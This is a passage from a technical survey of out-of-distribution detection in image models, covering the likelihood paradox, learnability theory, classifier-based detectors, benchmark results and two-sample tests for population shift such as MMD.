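and a low score marks an image as foreign. An ideal code gives an image of probability $q(x)$ a length of $-\log_2 q(x)$ bits, so this is a density ratio with $q(x)$ proportional to $2^{-L(x)}$. The implied foreign distribution strongly favours simple images. For the Glow model in the first table, the correction reverses the average ranking if the compressor needs at least 3,300 fewer bits for a house number than for a photograph.

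Both corrections can make detection worse when the assumption behind them is wrong. Kamkari and colleagues applied them to a flow trained on SVHN, whose density alone detects CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.987. The complexity correction reduced this to 0.771, because CIFAR-10 images take more bits to compress, which raises their scores. The background correction reduced it to 0.302. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and SVHN as the foreign one, where density alone fails, the complexity correction gave 0.835 and the background correction gave 0.299.

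A better result on CIFAR-10 against SVHN may also have little to do with the objects in the images. Wang and colleagues used their simple Gaussian to predict each pixel from the previous ones, then checked whether the errors were correlated vertically. This check doesn't model objects such as animals or digits, but it separated the two datasets with an AUROC of 0.95. When the foreign images came from CIFAR-100 classes unlike any in CIFAR-10, it reached only 0.60, compared with 0.49 for the density of PixelCNN++ and 0.61 for the complexity correction.

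### How far the problem persists

Better generative models have not removed the paradox. In Kamkari and colleagues' experiments, the diffusion model's density was as poor at detecting SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, as the flow's. Ding and colleagues also found that a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10's pixels gave SVHN images higher density than CIFAR-10 images. The two datasets were much easier to separate when the diffusion model was trained on features from a CIFAR-10 classifier instead.

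Lu and colleagues found that simpler images also tend to get higher density within a single dataset. They ranked CIFAR-10's test images by density under several models and compared each ranking with how well JPEG compresses the images. The rank correlation was 0.90 for PixelCNN++, 0.76 for a diffusion model and 0.73 for iGPT. It was 0.58 for I-JEPA, which learns image features and isn't designed to estimate density, so they derived a density from its Jacobian. DINOv2, another feature network, followed the pattern on ImageNet but not on enlarged CIFAR-10 images. Glow's ranking still had a correlation of 0.96 with simplicity after a JPEG-based version of the complexity correction.

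*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) gets flows to assign higher density to familiar images than to foreign ones by distorting each input before computing its density. The less an input resembles a stored set of familiar examples, the more the method distorts it. Familiar images still get higher density even if the flow receives only noise in place of the image, which suggests that the detection comes mostly from the comparison with stored examples.

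## Can a foreign input be recognised from in-distribution data alone?

A developer with only familiar data can measure how often a detector wrongly rejects familiar inputs, but not how often it accepts foreign ones. Any guarantee about foreign inputs therefore requires an assumption about where they lie. Learning theory shows which assumptions are strong enough, and most of them amount to some minimum distance between familiar and foreign inputs.

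### Detection as a learning problem

Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), treat detection as learning to separate two groups from examples of only one. The learner gets a sample from the familiar distribution $P$ and returns a set $A$ of inputs to accept. At test time, a share $\alpha$ of the inputs comes from a foreign distribution $Q$ that the learner has never seen. The error rate is

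$$R_\alpha(A) = (1-\alpha)\,P(X \notin A) + \alpha\,Q(X \in A)$$

Detection is learnable over a collection of pairs $(P, Q)$ if, as the sample grows, a single learner's error rate on every pair approaches the lowest that any rule could reach on that pair. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* connects this to the older problem of learning a set from positive examples only, which Natarajan studied in 1987.

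The collection can't include every pair of familiar and foreign distributions. *GradPCA* (2025) proves that, for any detector and any familiar distribution, some foreign distribution makes the detector no better than guessing. One example is a foreign distribution identical to the familiar one. The result is worse if the foreign distribution lies entirely inside the region the detector accepts, because the detector then misses every foreign input.

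### What overlap costs

If the two distributions overlap, every rule makes some errors. With densities $p$ and $q$, the lowest possible error rate is

$$\int \min\{(1-\alpha)\,p(x),\ \alpha\,q(x)\}\,dx$$

For example, let familiar inputs follow N(0, 1) and foreign inputs N(3, 1), with equal numbers of each at test time. The best rule accepts everything below 1.5 and is wrong 6.7% of the time, no matter how much data is available.

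The learner only has to approach the best possible rule, so the remaining error is not in itself a failure to learn. But the best rule depends on $\alpha$. If only 1% of inputs are foreign, the best cutoff is 3.03, which misses about half of the foreign inputs but has a total error of 0.6%, compared with 6.7% for a cutoff of 1.5. The training sample contains no foreign inputs, so it gives no information about how common they will be.

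Fang and colleagues turn this into a general proof. The error of any fixed rule is linear in $\alpha$. The best possible error is zero at $\alpha = 0$, achieved by a rule that accepts everything, and approaches zero as $\alpha$ approaches 1, where a rule can reject everything. A rule that matched the best error at both ends would have zero error everywhere in between, but overlap makes that impossible. So no single rule is close to the best for every $\alpha$.

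The theorem applies to almost any noisy continuous data, since two distributions with full support always overlap. The amount of overlap doesn't matter, so even N(0, 1) and N(40, 1) are unlearnable in this strict sense, although a cutoff at 20 separates them almost perfectly.

### A gap that no sample reveals

Fang and colleagues show that, for detectors built from standard neural networks, disjoint supports make detection learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital images is finite, but far too large for a sample to cover. If any image missing from the sample might be foreign, a learner can safely accept only the exact images it has seen.

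Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that disjoint supports are not enough for a learner to recognise foreign inputs in continuous spaces, whatever kind of rule it uses. Their argument places the foreign inputs in a gap too small for the learner to detect. Suppose familiar inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and the learner has a million of them. Cut out an interval of length $10^{-9}$, spread its probability over the rest, and put all the foreign inputs at one point inside the cut. The supports are then disjoint, but a million draws from the original distribution would miss the cut interval 99.9% of the time, so the learner can't tell whether there is a cut.

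Nor can it tell where a cut would be. Suppose it accepts a share $a$ of the interval on average. It then rejects about $1-a$ of the familiar inputs, and if the position of the cut is random, it accepts the foreign ones with probability $a$. Its average error is

$$(1-\alpha)(1-a) + \alpha a$$

This is never below the smaller of $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, so in the worst case no learner beats the better of accepting everything and rejecting everything. (Garov and Chaudhuri state a weaker lower bound, $\alpha(1-\alpha)$.) A larger sample doesn't help, because one can always make the cut shorter.

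The example also refutes a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable if the candidate rules are simple enough and include a nearly perfect one for each pair. Rules of the form "accept all of [0, 1] except one point" are about as simple as rules can be, and they include a perfect one for each pair in the example.

### A known gap

Detection becomes learnable if every foreign input is more than some known distance $\tau$ from the familiar support. A ball of radius $\tau$ around a training point then contains no foreign inputs, so the learner can accept any input in the union of these balls, as in Devroye and Wise's estimate of the support. Its only errors are rejections of familiar inputs that fall outside every ball. The probability of such an input is the missing mass at radius $\tau$, which goes to zero as the sample grows.

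If no two familiar inputs are more than $R$ apart, one can also say in advance how large a sample is enough. Garov and Chaudhuri divide the space into small cubes that each fit inside a ball of radius $\tau$ around any of their points. In $n$ dimensions, fewer than $M$ cubes are needed, and $N$ samples are enough to miss at most a share $\epsilon$ of familiar inputs with probability at least $1-\delta$:

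$$M = \left(\frac{2\sqrt{n}\,R}{\tau}\right)^n, \qquad N = \frac{M}{\epsilon}\ln\frac{M}{\delta}$$

With $R = 1$, $\tau = 0.1$ and both $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ at 1%, this gives about 900,000 samples in 2 dimensions and $5 \times 10^{21}$ in 10. Data near a low-dimensional surface need far fewer samples, as with the earlier bounds on missing mass.

This is uniform learnability, which means one sample size, fixed in advance, works for every pair in the collection. Non-uniform learnability is weaker. The learner still succeeds on every pair, but the number of samples it needs depends on the pair, and it must decide from the data when to stop.

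Without a limit on $R$, a known gap gives only non-uniform learnability. If $3N$ points lie far apart, and a random $2N$ of them are familiar and the other $N$ foreign, a learner with $N$ samples has seen at most half of the familiar points and can't distinguish the rest from the foreign ones. Its error is at least the smaller of $\alpha$ and $(1-\alpha)/2$. A bounded region can hold only a limited number of points separated by $\tau$, so this construction fails there once the sample is large enough.

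The non-uniform learner solves the problem by first finding an effective support. It centres a ball on one training point, draws more points, and sets the radius to the distance of the farthest one. About 1,060 draws are enough for the ball to hold at least 99.5% of the probability, with 99.5% confidence. The learner then applies the method for bounded data inside the ball. The number of further samples it needs depends on the ball's size, which is unknown until the points are drawn.

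### Smooth densities instead of a gap

The supports can also come arbitrarily close together if the densities change smoothly. Garov and Chaudhuri assume Hölder continuity, which limits how much a density $f$ can change over a given distance:

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le C\,\|x-y\|^\gamma$$

If the supports are disjoint and the foreign density is smooth, it is zero at every training point and at most $C r^\gamma$ within distance $r$ of one. Small balls around the training points then contain very little foreign probability, so the learner can accept these balls as before.

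If the familiar density is the smooth one, it must be zero at every foreign point. Any point where it exceeds $C r^\gamma$ is then more than $r$ from the foreign support. The learner divides the space into small cubes and accepts those with enough training points, which amounts to estimating a density level set. The method works because the assumption keeps foreign inputs out of the dense regions, even though low density alone doesn't show where they are.

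Smoothness also rules out the hidden cut. Suppose the density is 1 around a possible hole and can change by at most 10 per unit of distance. It then has to fall over a distance of at least 0.1 on each side of the hole, which removes at least 10% of the probability. A few hundred samples would reveal this loss. As with a fixed gap, we can predict the required sample size in advance only if the familiar data are bounded.

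Assuming a convex support is a weaker substitute. The convex hull of the training points then contains no foreign inputs, but it may contain hardly any new familiar ones, as when most of the probability lies on a circle. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection is still non-uniformly learnable if the familiar distribution also has a density, because the boundary of a convex set then has probability zero. In two or more dimensions, detection is not uniformly learnable, because such a distribution can still concentrate most of its probability in an arbitrarily thin ring.

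None of these results applies directly to data with Gaussian noise, because nothing lies outside the support. The natural fix is to require the effective supports to be separated. Suppose one set holds 99.9% of familiar inputs, another holds 99.9% of foreign inputs, and the two are more than $\tau$ apart. Balls around the training points in the first set then cover at most 0.1% of foreign inputs. But a million training points would include about 1,000 from outside that set, and the balls around those could cover many foreign inputs. The learner would first have to discard isolated training points, as DBSCAN does.

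Guaranteed detection therefore requires familiar and foreign inputs to be separate at some scale, and a sample large enough to resolve that scale. We can check from the familiar sample whether it is large enough, but not whether the separation exists. These guarantees also cover the worst pair in the collection. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well because real foreign inputs are not chosen by an adversary.

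### Distance and confidence inside a classifier

Most practical detectors test for this separation inside a trained classifier. An image classifier turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers called features, $\phi(x)$, and a final layer combines them into one score per class, called a logit.

Feature-based detectors measure how far $\phi(x)$ is from the features of the training images. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which uses the average features $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes the spread within classes:

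$$d(x)^2 = \min_c\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ converts distances into units of standard deviation, so a distance of 6 counts as 3 in a direction where the standard deviation is 2. With a cutoff on $d(x)$, the accepted region is a union of ellipsoids around the class averages. This region serves the same purpose as the union of balls, with the features as coordinates.

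Confidence-based detectors use the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function turns these into class probabilities, and the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest:

$$\text{MSP}(x) = \max_c \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^K e^{z_j}}$$

Ideally, a familiar image produces one dominant logit and a foreign image produces several similar ones. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, observed this pattern with CLIP, a network that matches images to text. The top logit was higher and the others were lower for images from 100 familiar ImageNet classes than for foreign images from iNaturalist. Their detector averages the gap between the top logit and the next few. To choose how many to include, they simulate foreign inputs by mixing the features of familiar images and adding noise, so this choice again relies on a guess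 about what foreign inputs look like.

Confidence doesn't measure closeness to the training data. With logits of 2, 0 and 0, the MSP is 0.79. Doubling all the features doubles the logits (ignoring constant terms) and raises the MSP to 0.96, even though the features may now be far from those of any training image. The region where the MSP exceeds a threshold therefore extends indefinitely in some directions, unlike a union of balls or ellipsoids.

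### Differences the classifier has no reason to learn

Both kinds of detector need the classifier to preserve the differences between familiar and foreign inputs, but it is trained only to separate the familiar classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* demonstrates this with a network trained on CIFAR-10's aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The network classified 95% of new images from these classes correctly, but its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. Fur and four legs are enough to tell a cat from a truck, so training did not require the network to learn how cats differ from dogs.

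A classifier's confidence can fail in the same way. A small network trained on cars and trucks confidently classified dogs as trucks, and its confidence scores had nearly the same distribution as for real trucks. In the theory's terms, two supports can be far apart in image space and still overlap in feature space.

The researchers trained "oracle" classifiers on the features of both familiar and foreign images to find out how much a better detector could gain. They used four ImageNet networks and three foreign datasets, ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist. The oracles still made errors on new images, especially on ImageNet-OOD, whose classes are most like the familiar ones. The researchers call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because the oracles were linear and a curved boundary might separate the features better. Earlier layers of the network may also contain information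 that is missing from the last features. But the oracles were trained on labelled foreign examples, which a real detector doesn't have, so their errors do show that the choice of distance isn't the only problem.

Even when the features contain the difference between familiar and foreign images, it may be hard to find. The researchers computed the main directions of variation in the combined familiar and foreign features, and kept whichever number of them, between 32 and 256, gave the Mahalanobis distance its best AUROC. This improved the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For one network, however, the 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. The right directions therefore depend on which foreign images arrive, so nobody could choose them from familiar images alone.

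### Uncertainty about the class

A classifier can also be uncertain about a familiar image. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mug. On average, networks were much less confident about photographs with several correct labels than about other familiar images. Confidence scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

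Classifiers often mistake foreign images for familiar ones too. They were about as confident on the "striped" images in Textures as on familiar photographs, so confidence scores separated the two little better than chance. Across 14 ImageNet networks and the same three foreign sets, a cutoff that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of foreign ones on average. Part of this rate reflects labelling errors, because some of those foreign images contain familiar objects, as the audit of Textures showed. But even the largest network accepted 56% of the images in ImageNet-OOD, which excludes familiar classes much more carefully.

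Combining distance and confidence scores helps only if they fail on different images. Adding the two scores improved detection for some networks on Textures but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, had more success by separating the two signals first. They split an image's features into the part that determines the logit of the predicted class and a remainder that doesn't affect this logit. For familiar images of a given class, the remainder tends to point in a characteristic direction. Adding a score for this direction to a confidence score raised the average AUROC from 0.806 to 0.849 over five combinations of network and familiar dataset. A classifier can therefore retain useful information that isn't needed for its predictions, though its training doesn't guarantee this. The method was slightly worse than the best alternative when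 CIFAR-100 was familiar and CIFAR-10 foreign, which Yang and colleagues attribute to remainders that point in similar directions.

### Foreign examples, ensembles and larger models

Outlier exposure trains a classifier to make uncertain predictions on some foreign images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* found that this improved the detection of most foreign datasets, but not of MNIST's handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers used in training. Outlier exposure also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes photographed or processed differently. A classifier trained to be uncertain about a wide range of images may also become uncertain about unusual images it should recognise.

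One can instead add an explicit "anything else" class. The researchers trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as foreign because they resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like anything in the extra class.

Another approach is to use an ensemble, which is several models trained on the same data. The models should agree on familiar inputs and disagree on foreign ones, where the data leave room for different answers. This kind of disagreement is called epistemic uncertainty. According to the paper, it disappears as the training set grows, even though foreign inputs still exist. The researchers tested this by keeping a network's features fixed and estimating the uncertainty in a final layer that distinguished aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. Adding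 familiar training data made detection of foreign inputs worse, until it was nearly the same as with a single model.

The argument is convincing for a linear layer, because enough data determine its weights and therefore its predictions everywhere. It is less convincing for more flexible models, because if the data don't cover the whole space, two functions can agree on every familiar input and still differ elsewhere. If an ensemble included both, they would keep disagreeing on foreign inputs however much familiar data one collected. A last-layer experiment can't show whether trained networks actually differ in this way, because ensemble members that share the same features will all miss any foreign input that those features don't distinguish from familiar ones.

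Larger models trained on more varied images learn more features, and detection usually improves. But it improved slowly on the hardest comparison, ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD. Even with features from the largest network tested, a version of DINOv2 trained on internet images, the oracle's AUROC was below 0.95. The best ordinary detector did worse than the oracle, and using foreign images to help choose directions closed much of the gap.

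Some large gains in detection occurred because the networks had already learned about the "foreign" classes. Networks first trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of ImageNet-OOD's images, were much better at detecting those images, while their accuracy on familiar images changed little.

### Why detectors do well on many benchmarks

Detectors nevertheless do very well on many standard tests. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses features from DINOv3, a network trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images, and measures the Mahalanobis distance without class labels either. Over nine pairs of datasets, AUROC averaged 0.984 with the smallest of three networks and 0.994 with the largest, and it reached 1.000 on many of the pairs. *Vision Also You Need* (2026), which uses a language model that can process images,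 reports an average of 0.996 on far foreign data.

These results show that simple distances can work extremely well with the right features. The same distance does much worse with an ordinary ImageNet classifier. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports that its average AUROC on three far foreign sets was 0.74, compared with 0.85 for MSP. The datasets differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it fits the other evidence that the features matter more than the formula.

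Detectors score lower when the foreign classes are more like the familiar ones. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tests a CLIP-based detector that compares images with descriptions of things outside the familiar classes. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) compares several detectors on ImageNet, including MSP and ViM, which combines features and logits. The table gives AUROCs from these two papers and from *CORE*. SSB-Hard's classes were chosen for their similarity to ImageNet's.

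| Detector | Familiar data | Far foreign data | Near foreign data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with negative texts | CIFAR-10 | 1.000 (MNIST) | 0.918 (CIFAR-100) |
| CLIP with negative texts | ImageNet | 0.967 (Textures) | 0.842 (NINCO) |
| CORE | ImageNet | 0.986 (iNaturalist) | 0.831 (SSB-Hard) |
| ViM | ImageNet | 0.993 (iNaturalist) | 0.765 (SSB-Hard) |
| MSP | ImageNet | 0.940 (iNaturalist) | 0.769 (SSB-Hard) |

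ViM is clearly better than MSP on iNaturalist but no better on SSB-Hard, so its advantage doesn't carry over to classes that are harder to distinguish. A detector can also have an AUROC of 0.842 and still have a high error rate. At the cutoff that accepts 95% of ImageNet images, the CLIP-based detector accepts 61% of NINCO images.

The far benchmarks come close to satisfying the assumption of a known gap. Fang and colleagues define far detection by such a gap and give CIFAR-10 against MNIST as an example, because photographs and handwritten digits differ in both subject and style. They note that near detection may involve overlap, and leave open when near detection is possible. Garov and Chaudhuri also cite ImageNet against ImageNet-O as a case of separation, but about a fifth of the ImageNet-O images in the earlier audit contained a familiar object, so no gap can exist for those images.

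The best results also depend on features that nobody could have learned from the familiar dataset alone. A network trained on images from across the internet has probably seen digits, house numbers, faces and textures. A detector that uses its features may need only familiar examples to set its averages and cutoff, but it relies on the much broader training data to tell familiar inputs from foreign ones. This helps developers as long as the foreign inputs are of a kind that the broader data covers.

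Benchmarks also let a developer pick a detector that suits the foreign data. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, none of the 17 detectors was best in all five settings. One of them, ASH, which sets small features to zero, had an average AUROC of 0.837 with one ImageNet network but 0.368 with another, which is well below chance. Nearest-neighbour distance on the second network scored 0.778 with all the training images as references but 0.448 with 1% of them. A developer who has no foreign examples can't run this comparison before deployment.

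When the foreign inputs come from the same narrow domain as the familiar ones, detection is often much harder. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) tests classifiers on classes from their own domain that were left out of training. On food images, nine standard detectors had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.67 with one type of network. On satellite images, their AUROCs were between 0.80 and 0.90, so a narrow domain doesn't always prevent separation.

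*MOOD* (2026) reports an even weaker result for models that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 settings, the median AUROC of every unsupervised detector was within 0.01 of chance, and the best detector had a mean of 0.531. Supervised probes, which learn from labelled examples, averaged 0.54, with strong results in a minority of settings. This suggests that in most settings the models' features held little information that could separate foreign inputs from in-distribution ones, so a better distance or confidence score would not have helped much.

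## When is a shift between two whole populations detected?

A developer who can't tell whether a single input is foreign may still be able to tell that a batch of inputs comes from a different population. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines OOD by comparing whole distributions.

Suppose familiar inputs follow N(0, 1) and the population shifts to N(0.1, 1). The density ratio of new to old is $e^{0.1x - 0.005}$, so even an input at 2 is only about 1.2 times as likely after the shift as before. The best test for single inputs flags high values, and its AUROC is only 0.53. With a cutoff that flags 5% of old inputs, it flags 6.1% of new ones.

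A batch gives much better evidence, because many small ratios multiply. The mean of $n$ inputs has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a two-sided test of the mean at the 5% level detects the shift with 90% probability when

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 1.28}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}050$$

This assumes the developer knows the old mean exactly. Estimating it from an equally large sample doubles the requirement to about 2,100 inputs from each population.

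None of these inputs has to lie outside an effective support. The interval from −1.96 to 1.96 holds 95% of the old population and 94.9% of the new one. A monitor that only counted how many inputs fell outside the interval would need about 380,000 inputs in total to detect the shift equally reliably.

A test on the mean can also miss an obviously foreign input. A single input at 40 moves the mean of a batch of 1,050 by only 0.038, which is about 1.2 standard deviations of the mean and not enough to reject the hypothesis of no shift.

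### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test starts from the hypothesis that two samples come from the same distribution. Its level is the probability of rejecting this hypothesis when it is true, and its power is the probability of rejecting it when it is false. A permutation test is a common way to set the threshold for rejection. It measures the difference between the samples, then pools all the inputs, splits them at random into two new groups many times, and measures the difference each time. It rejects the hypothesis if the original difference is among the largest 5%.

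The measure of difference can be a classifier's accuracy. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, label one sample 0 and the other 1, mix them, train a classifier on part of the mixture and measure its accuracy on the rest. If the distributions are the same, the accuracy on $n$ held-out inputs has mean 1/2 and standard deviation $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. If the classifier's true accuracy is $1/2 + \epsilon$, the power at level $\alpha$ is approximately

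$$\Phi\left(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{n} - \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)/2}{\sqrt{1/4 - \epsilon^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian.

For the two Gaussians above, the best classifier assigns every input above 0.05 to the new population and is right 52% of the time. Even if this rule were known in advance, the accuracy test would need about 5,400 held-out inputs for 90% power at the 5% level. A one-sided test comparing the two sample means needs fewer inputs, about 3,400 in total, because accuracy ignores how far each input is from the cutoff.

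With a classifier, nobody has to specify beforehand what kind of difference to look for. The inputs it assigns most confidently to one population also help to show what changed. But the inputs used to train it can't be reused for the test. A more flexible classifier can find more complicated differences but usually needs more training data, which leaves fewer inputs for measuring its accuracy.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the difference without training a classifier. It uses a kernel $\kappa(x, y)$, a function that is large when $x$ and $y$ are close together. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\|x-y\|^2/2h^2)$, where $h$ is the width. If $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from $P$, and $Y$ and $Y'$ from $Q$, then

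$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[\kappa(X, X')] + \mathbb{E}[\kappa(Y, Y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\kappa(X, Y)]$$

This compares how similar inputs are within each population with how similar they are across the two. Averaging the kernel over pairs of sampled inputs gives an estimate.

### Kernel width as resolution

*Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures* (Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues, 2009) proves that MMD with a Gaussian kernel is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It also shows that very different distributions can have an MMD arbitrarily close to zero if they differ only in fine detail.

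A circle of length 1 gives a simple example. Let one density be uniform and the other be $1 + \cos(2\pi kx)$, which has $k$ evenly spaced peaks. Both have the whole circle as their support. Their total variation distance is

$$\frac{1}{2}\int_0^1 |\cos(2\pi kx)|\,dx = \frac{1}{\pi} \approx 0.32$$

for every $k$. Increasing $k$ makes the peaks narrower and more numerous but doesn't bring the distributions closer together in this sense.

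MMD behaves differently. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, write squared MMD as a weighted sum of the squared differences between two distributions at each frequency, with weights that depend on the kernel. The two densities on the circle differ only at frequency $k$. With a Gaussian kernel wrapped around the circle, the result is

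$$\text{MMD}^2 = h\sqrt{\pi/2}\;e^{-2\pi^2k^2h^2}$$

At $h = 0.1$, the exponential factor is 0.82 for $k = 1$ and 0.007 for $k = 5$. The kernel averages over a distance of about $h$, so peaks and troughs closer together than that nearly cancel.

A narrower kernel separates the two densities again but makes the estimate noisier, because fewer pairs of inputs are close enough to contribute to it. The table gives the approximate number of samples needed from each density for squared MMD to be three times the standard deviation its estimate would have if the densities were identical.

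| Kernel width | One peak ($k = 1$) | Five peaks ($k = 5$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28 | 3,200 |
| 0.02 | 62 | 75 |

Reducing the width from 0.1 to 0.02 roughly doubles the sample needed to detect one peak, but reduces the sample needed to detect five peaks by a factor of about 40. The best width therefore depends on the scale of the difference, which the developer usually doesn't know. Someone who knew the second density exactly could use the density ratio and would need the same number of inputs for every $k$.

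The distinction between nominal and effective support applies to frequencies too. The Gaussian kernel gives every frequency a positive weight, so MMD can in principle detect any difference. But nearly all the weight is on low frequencies, so with a finite sample MMD can easily miss a difference that lies only in high frequencies.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also has limited resolution. It uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which give the share of inputs below each value. On the circle, cut open at 0, this gap is $1/(2\pi k)$ for $k$ peaks, falling from 0.16 for one peak to 0.03 for five. The required sample therefore grows like $k^2$, much more slowly than the exponential growth with a fixed kernel.

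Many researchers set the width to the median distance between inputs, which is convenient, but this distance need not match the scale at which two populations differ. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) compared a mixture of several Gaussians with a single Gaussian that had the same mean and covariance. With 10,000 samples, the estimated MMD varied strongly with the width, and widths that were too small or too large gave poor results.

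### Many dimensions

Reddi and colleagues point out that tests based on MMD can have low power in high dimensions, even though the error in estimating MMD doesn't grow with the dimension. If the true MMD shrinks towards zero as dimensions are added, even a small, constant error can make it undetectable. MMD's reputation for working well in high dimensions is based partly on the fact that this error doesn't grow.

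Reddi and colleagues also argue that many earlier simulations made the problem easier as the dimension grew. If the mean moves by 1 in every coordinate, each new coordinate adds evidence. For a fair comparison, they keep the Kullback–Leibler divergence constant, which is the average log density ratio for draws from one of the two distributions. One way to do this is to move the mean by 1 in only one coordinate.

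The median rule gives a kernel width proportional to the square root of the dimension. With that width, squared MMD in this example is about 0.03 in 10 dimensions and 0.0004 in 1,000. With a fixed width of about 1, it is about $10^{-239}$ in 1,000 dimensions. The test's power fell as the dimension rose at every width tried. Some loss is unavoidable when the changed coordinate isn't known in advance, because the test then also includes the noise in the other 999.

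The median rule was the best choice for Gaussian data but not in general. For data from Laplace distributions, with a matching kernel, it made MMD exponentially small, and a much larger width worked better. But *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* (2022) reports cases where power increases as the width decreases.

Testing one variable at a time avoids having to choose a kernel but misses changes in how variables relate to each other. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) drew 50,000 pairs of independent standard Gaussians and 50,000 pairs with a correlation of 0.2. Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the separate variables detected no significant difference (p = 0.33 and 0.60). Each variable has the same distribution in both populations, so these tests could not have detected the change. A direct test of the correlation would have 90% power to detect it with about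 260 pairs.

### Detecting shifts in images

In *Failing Loudly* (2018), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton made the standard early comparison of these methods on images. They altered the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets by adding noise, rotating and shifting images, removing examples of one class, or making small changes designed to mislead a classifier. They varied the strength of each change and the share of images affected, then used samples of 10 to 10,000 test images to test for a difference from unaltered images at the 5% significance level.

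Most of the methods first reduced each image to a short list of numbers. One used the 10 class probabilities from an ordinary image classifier and ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each. Another ran the same test on each raw pixel, and a third trained a classifier to distinguish the two sets of images. The last method in the table applied MMD to the output of an untrained network that compresses each image to 32 numbers. The table gives the share of shifts detected.

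| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Trained two-sample classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| MMD on compressed images | 20% | 43% | 61% | not tested |

Class probabilities do better partly because they require fewer tests. The researchers kept the overall false-alarm rate at 5% by dividing 5% by the number of tests. A test on one of 10 class probabilities therefore needs a p-value of 0.005 or lower to detect a shift, while a test on one of CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values needs 0.000016 or lower. But reducing the inputs to fewer values can also remove the difference between the populations, for instance if the classifier gives dogs the same probabilities as cats.

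Shifts that affected only some of the images were much harder to detect. Using class probabilities and 100 images, the researchers detected 64% of shifts that affected every image but only 25% of those that affected one image in ten. They suggest that single-input detectors may work better when few images are affected. This is plausible if each altered image is unusual on its own, but not if the alteration is as slight as the shift from N(0, 1) to N(0.1, 1).

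The tests also found a difference between MNIST's training and test sets. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. By the strict definition, MNIST's test set is therefore OOD for a model trained on MNIST, although it is the standard example of ID data. The difference did not noticeably harm the classifier.

### Differences too small to matter

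Two real populations are almost never identical, so with enough data a good two-sample test will nearly always detect a difference. If the mean shifts by 0.001 standard deviations, the test of the mean detects it with 90% power after about 10.5 million inputs. A large online service might collect that many in a day, but a shift this small wouldn't justify retraining a model.

A closeness test instead checks whether the distance between two populations exceeds a set tolerance. In *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025) build such a test from a version of MMD that also accounts for how concentrated each population is. They suggest setting the tolerance from a pair of datasets whose difference is known to be acceptable, such as two image collections on which the same model works well.

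They tried this on features from an ImageNet classifier, using samples of 150 images from four variants of ImageNet. The test ranked the variants by distance from ImageNet in the same order as the classifier's loss of accuracy. However, the reported loss for ImageNet-V2 is oddly large, at 75 percentage points. The makers of that set of photographs imitated ImageNet's collection process and reported losses of 11 to 14 points. Even the reported loss for sketches is smaller, at 53 points. The agreement between the two rankings is therefore weak evidence that the distance predicts harm.

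The kernel's resolution also limits which shifts a tolerance can rule out. On the circle, with a kernel width of 0.1, any tolerance loose enough to accept the one-peak density would also accept the five-peak density, regardless of the amount of data. That is fine if the model's errors don't depend on such fine detail, but the test can't be used to check whether they do.

### Harmful and harmless shifts

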